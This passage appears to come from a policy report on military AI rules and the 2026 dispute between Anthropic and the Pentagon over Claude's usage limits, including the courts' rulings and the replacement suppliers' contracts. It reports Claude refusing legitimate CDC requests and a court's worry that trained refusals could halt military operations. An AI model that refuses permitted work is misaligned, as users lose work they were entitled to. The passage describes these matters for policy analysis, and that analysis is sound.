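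Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a "department instruction", so the four officials whose requirements didn't match the tenets may not have broken a rule. The survey is stronger evidence that the department hasn't turned its principles into ordinary requirements than that staff are ignoring orders.

### Britain and China

Britain's rules cover more kinds of AI than Directive 3000.09 does. The Ministry of Defence adopted five principles in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. JSP 936, a November 2024 policy, sets out how defence organisations should apply them to AI in general, including software that only gives advice. A British model that ranked targets would therefore be covered whether or not it counted as a weapon. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets,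 Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one.

The British system also puts a named person in charge in each main defence organisation, a Responsible AI Senior Officer who accounts for how the organisation applies the policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) assesses how mature and effective this arrangement is, using statements from the officers themselves. Publishing the assessment is useful, but the ministry is assessing itself. GAO is independent of the department it audits, so its ten answers are in one respect better evidence than a fuller British self-assessment would be.

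China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, it called for weapons to stay under human control and for people to be able to stop them at any time. The paper is a diplomatic text addressed to all states, not an order to Chinese officers, and it deals more with weapons than with software that advises military staff. The People's Liberation Army may have detailed internal rules, but without the text or an outside audit, nobody abroad can tell how strict they are or whether units follow them.

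### What Congress has passed and proposed

American rules on military AI are mostly department policy, which the department can change on its own. Its Barrier Removal Board can also waive requirements that don't come from statute. A law would be harder to set aside, and several members of Congress have proposed one.

| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 defence authorisation act | Congress must hear about waivers of Directive 3000.09 | In force |
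| S. 4697, the HALO Act | A named commander, records and tests for weapons whose AI recommends targets | Introduced on 8 June 2026 and sent to committee |
| 2027 defence authorisation act, Senate version | Puts much of the directive into law and adds detail | Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026 |
| 2027 defence authorisation act, House version | Tells the department to update the directive itself | Armed Services Committee approved it on 5 June 2026 |

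Under the provision already in force, the department must tell Congress's defence committees about a waiver within 30 days, including the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver will last, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. This makes it harder to use "urgent military need" to avoid the review without Congress knowing. The requirement doesn't apply to a target-ranking model, which can be used without a waiver because it isn't subject to the review.

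Senator Adam Schiff's bill S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), comes closest to dealing with that model. It would apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". One commander would be accountable for each engagement, or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed. The system would have to record the data, the logic of the decision and the operators' actions in enough detail for a later review. It would also have to show operators how good and complete its data were, which might have drawn attention to the eight-month-old report in the depot case.

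The bill also has gaps. It regulates weapon systems that contain such AI, so the department could argue that a separate planning platform isn't a weapon system. Like the directive, it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, but it doesn't clearly separate them from autonomous ones. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention. Read literally, the word "or" would include software that only identifies targets, but the bill elsewhere lists identification as a semi-autonomous function. A court or a department lawyer would have to decide which reading applies. Testing whether operators have enough time to judge a recommendation and can reject it is also optional, because the bill says only that such tests "may" take place.

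The bill would hold the department to its ethical principles and its 2022 plan "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so Hegseth's redefinition, which came a year later, would not count. The defence secretary would also have to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect.

Congress passes an authorisation act every year, so these acts have better prospects than a stand-alone bill. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 incorporates a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with the agreement of the committee's Republican majority. Liang describes it as largely supportive of autonomous weapons and of generative AI. It would still require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", a way for operators to intervene, records of how the system selected targets, and a central store of failures and near misses. It would ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but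 it omits the ban on AI choosing nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June.

In July, Liang was unsure whether the Senate provisions would survive to final passage, because the House version is shorter and leaves much more to the department. The Senate draft relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the administration's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

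## Can the company that makes a model limit how a military uses it?

A company can try to limit military use of its model through the contract, by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by keeping enough technical access to spot and block misuse. All three work less well on a classified network, where the company may be unable to see what people ask the model to do. A company that insists on a limit can also lose business. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense moved to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two restrictions on Claude. One court has since ruled against the department and another in its favour.

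### Contracts, refusals and technical access

A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with a model. On an ordinary commercial service, the company can enforce the policy because prompts pass through its systems. Software can scan them for signs of misuse, and staff can close accounts.

A developer can train a model to decline certain requests. These refusals are built into the model, so they don't require anyone to monitor its use. But the model has little information beyond the text of the prompt, and a disease researcher's question can look much like a dangerous one. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

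The same order explains how these controls differ on the department's systems. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but can't block a reply, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. Once the department or a contractor has installed a model, Anthropic can't alter it or switch it off, and any trained refusals stay the same until a new version replaces it. Cloud providers and the department test each new version before approving it for use.

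The company is left with its usage policy, which the court calls "a purely contractual limit". The company would probably learn of a breach only from a leak, a news report or a contractor who disclosed it.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the defence department cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones, and by January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always forbidden lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

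In autumn 2025, during talks about Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that Congress hadn't written surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy that redefined Responsible AI and required officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

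Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had come to doubt that the department could depend on Anthropic. He told the court that at a December meeting, the company's leaders had said officials would have to call in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record link this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working."

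Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use of Claude. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. A company that can't see how a customer uses its model has few ways to find out other than asking, though a commander would understandably dislike the question.

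On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new term. If he didn't, the department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Those threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

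The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The air campaign against Iran, in which US forces used Claude through Maven, began a day later.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. Michael's four-page supporting memorandum was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

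### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. The first law, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010 and covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function.

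On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the first designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and failed to meet the terms of section 3252. She also blocked the ban across federal agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. It argued only that it couldn't trust the company.

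Before that ruling, government lawyers had described a much narrower ban than the one in Hegseth's post. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under the section 3252 designation, contractors could also use it, under a general licence, to write software for the department's systems.

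The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the second designation as case No. 26-1049. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

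Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, so shaping how Claude behaves is enough to count as manipulation even if Anthropic's intentions are "noble". Anthropic said it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber". The majority also pointed to several occasions when built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

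Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's main worry, that overly constrained models might end up "shutting down unexpectedly" and cause important operations to fail. Once a model is running on the department's servers, a contract clause can't cause this, but a trained refusal could. Testing can't entirely rule out such refusals. A new version that answers 3,000 test prompts without a refusal could still refuse up to ten of the 10,000 prompts a headquarters sends it each day. The same is true of a model whose maker has accepted "any lawful use", since that maker also trains its model to refuse some requests. The majority's concern is therefore a good reason to test every supplier's models for refusals and keep the old version available, but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic.

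Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in the 2018 law beside words such as "sabotage", so Congress must have meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any replacement supplier would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The courts also disagreed about Anthropic's claim that the government had punished it for its opinions. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the D.C. Circuit majority's timeline, which counts against that claim. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, and the department had still given it a contract. Hegseth acted only after Anthropic refused the new term. The timeline is fairly persuasive evidence that this refusal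 triggered the exclusion from the supply chain. It does much less to explain the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which wasn't needed to settle a disagreement over one contract. Only Judge Lin was reviewing that ban, so the two rulings conflict less than they appear to.

The second designation remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive.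 Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee Anthropic a win.

Even if Anthropic won its lawsuits outright, Claude wouldn't return to the department's networks as a result. Judge Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, and the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The lawsuits are about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, beyond no longer buying from it.

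### What the replacement suppliers agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It has published what it calls the relevant contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* lists the uses it rules out. The two companies' limits look similar on paper:

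| | Anthropic (Claude Gov) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Many national security uses, with some forbidden | "All lawful purposes" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
| Automated decisions | Not one of the two disputed limits | No high-stakes ones, such as "social credit" |
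| Technical control after installation | None | Runs its own safeguards and updates the classifiers that check for misuse |

The bottom row is surprising because OpenAI describes more technical control than Anthropic had, including the ability to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If its classifiers can block replies as well as flag them, OpenAI is more able to interrupt a military task than Anthropic was. The department accepted this arrangement, which suggests that it mainly objected to Anthropic deciding which lawful uses were off limits.

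OpenAI and its critics disagree about how much its red lines add to existing law. The blogger drew337494 argues in *Perfectly Transparent* that the contract's reference to Directive 3000.09 only requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons, because the directive doesn't forbid them. In a leaked memo, Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI replies that it is confident its models can't power autonomous weapons, given the combination of its safeguards, the contract and existing law. It also told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be labelled a supply-chain risk.

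A classifier would have trouble with some military requests, even if OpenAI runs it honestly. A request to rank sixty ammunition depots reads the same whether an officer will study the list or a program will send it straight to armed drones. To tell these uses apart, the company would need to know what happens after the model answers.

On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purpose of all eight agreements as "lawful operational use". That phrase could describe a contract with no limits beyond the law, but it could also describe OpenAI's, so readers can't tell from it whether Google, xAI or the others negotiated their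 own restrictions or monitoring. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), senators complained that the department had told Congress and the public little about its use of these tools.

The eight companies also sell different things. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run cloud services, so they may operate the servers that hold another company's model. Reflection makes open-source AI, according to DW. If the department runs an open model on its own machines, the maker has no technical control over it and can limit its use only through a licence.

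Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that the department aims to avoid depending on any one supplier. This is sensible procurement, but it weakens every supplier's limits on how its model is used. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If seven companies refuse a task and the eighth accepts, the department can still carry it out, though perhaps with a less suitable model.

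### Should a supplier have any say?

The argument for the government begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut a budget, and courts can enforce the law. None of them chose Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman. Another supplier could set limits that people who like Anthropic's two limits would dislike, such as forbidding its model from helping to defend a particular ally. A company could also change its terms under pressure from investors or a foreign government. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks of new technology.

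There is also a practical argument against company limits. Suppose a ship's crew is using a model to sort incoming drones from civilian aircraft, and the contract forbids "autonomous warfare" without defining it. The crew has thirty seconds to decide whether switching to an automatic mode would breach the contract, and can't reach the company in time. With eight suppliers, the crew might face eight definitions. Even if the company never intends to interfere, an unsure crew may hesitate or avoid a useful tool. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, Thayer (2026) similarly objects to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

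However, the maker may know more than the buyer about where a model fails. Amodei told the department that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A missile manufacturer that knew its seeker failed in snow would be expected to tell the customer, and few people would call that a veto over military operations. But a manufacturer normally lets the buyer decide whether to heed the warning, whereas Anthropic's limits forbade the use. Still, a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe or wrong, as Google did when it left the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review.

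A supplier's refusal matters most where the law doesn't yet address what a model makes possible. Suppose an agency may lawfully hold records on the 300,000 residents of a city. At half an hour per person, profiling everyone would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of work for one analyst. That much labor made a law against it unnecessary. A language model might finish in days, and terms that allow "any lawful use" would permit it. A law passed by Congress would be better than relying on a company, but until there is one, the supplier may be the only party able to refuse.

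It is a weak check, though. Anthropic couldn't see whether the department was keeping to the terms, had already given up most of its other restrictions, and lost its place to competitors within hours. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose. If so, the limits made little difference to how the department used Claude.

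The two sides agree on more than the insults of February suggest. Thayer accepts that "A company may criticize the government and decline its business," and Judge Lin accepts that the government may buy elsewhere. Under both principles, elected officials can still decide how the military fights. The harder case is a penalty beyond losing the contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* warns that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. A company that knows its model is unreliable for some task would then have a reason not to say so, which would leave commanders worse informed.

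### Would a limit on autonomous weapons cover the depot?

In the depot case, an officer approves the strike, so a limit on autonomous weapons would leave most of the model's work untouched. On a plain reading, it would apply roughly as follows:

| What the model does | Who or what picks the target | Would the limit forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the forty reports | An officer | No |
| Ranks the depot against sixty other sites | An officer, from the model's list | No |
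| Turns "destroy vehicles on this road" into routes for armed drones that attack without approval | The drones' software | Probably, unless planning a route doesn't count as directing a weapon |
| Writes the recognition software for those drones | The drones' software | Only if the limit covers design as well as use |

Anthropic's conduct fits this reading. Its terms expressly allowed foreign intelligence analysis, and Amodei said in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations. Claude was part of Maven throughout the dispute. A summary that left out the food charity would not have broken either of Anthropic's two limits, and OpenAI's red lines wouldn't obviously forbid it either.

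OpenAI's promise to keep its models off "edge devices" (hardware such as the drone itself) changes little here. A model planning from the cloud could still decide where armed drones go and what "vehicles" means. Keeping the model off the drone is a real restriction because it stops the model from making the final decision on board, but a simpler program could make that decision.

Amodei's reliability argument also applies to uses that the limit he defended would allow. If Claude isn't reliable enough to select targets without a person, the evidence that model-written briefs omit information is a reason to worry about target summaries too, especially when the reviewing officer has only a few minutes. Anthropic could reply that the officer is there to catch the mistakes, which is also the department's position.

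A supplier could write a narrower condition for this work, such as requiring the screen to list every report that a target summary doesn't cite. This condition would give the company no say over which targets to strike. Anthropic would have had no way to check compliance on Claude Gov. The department could adopt the same rule for every supplier's model, and it has the access needed to check compliance.
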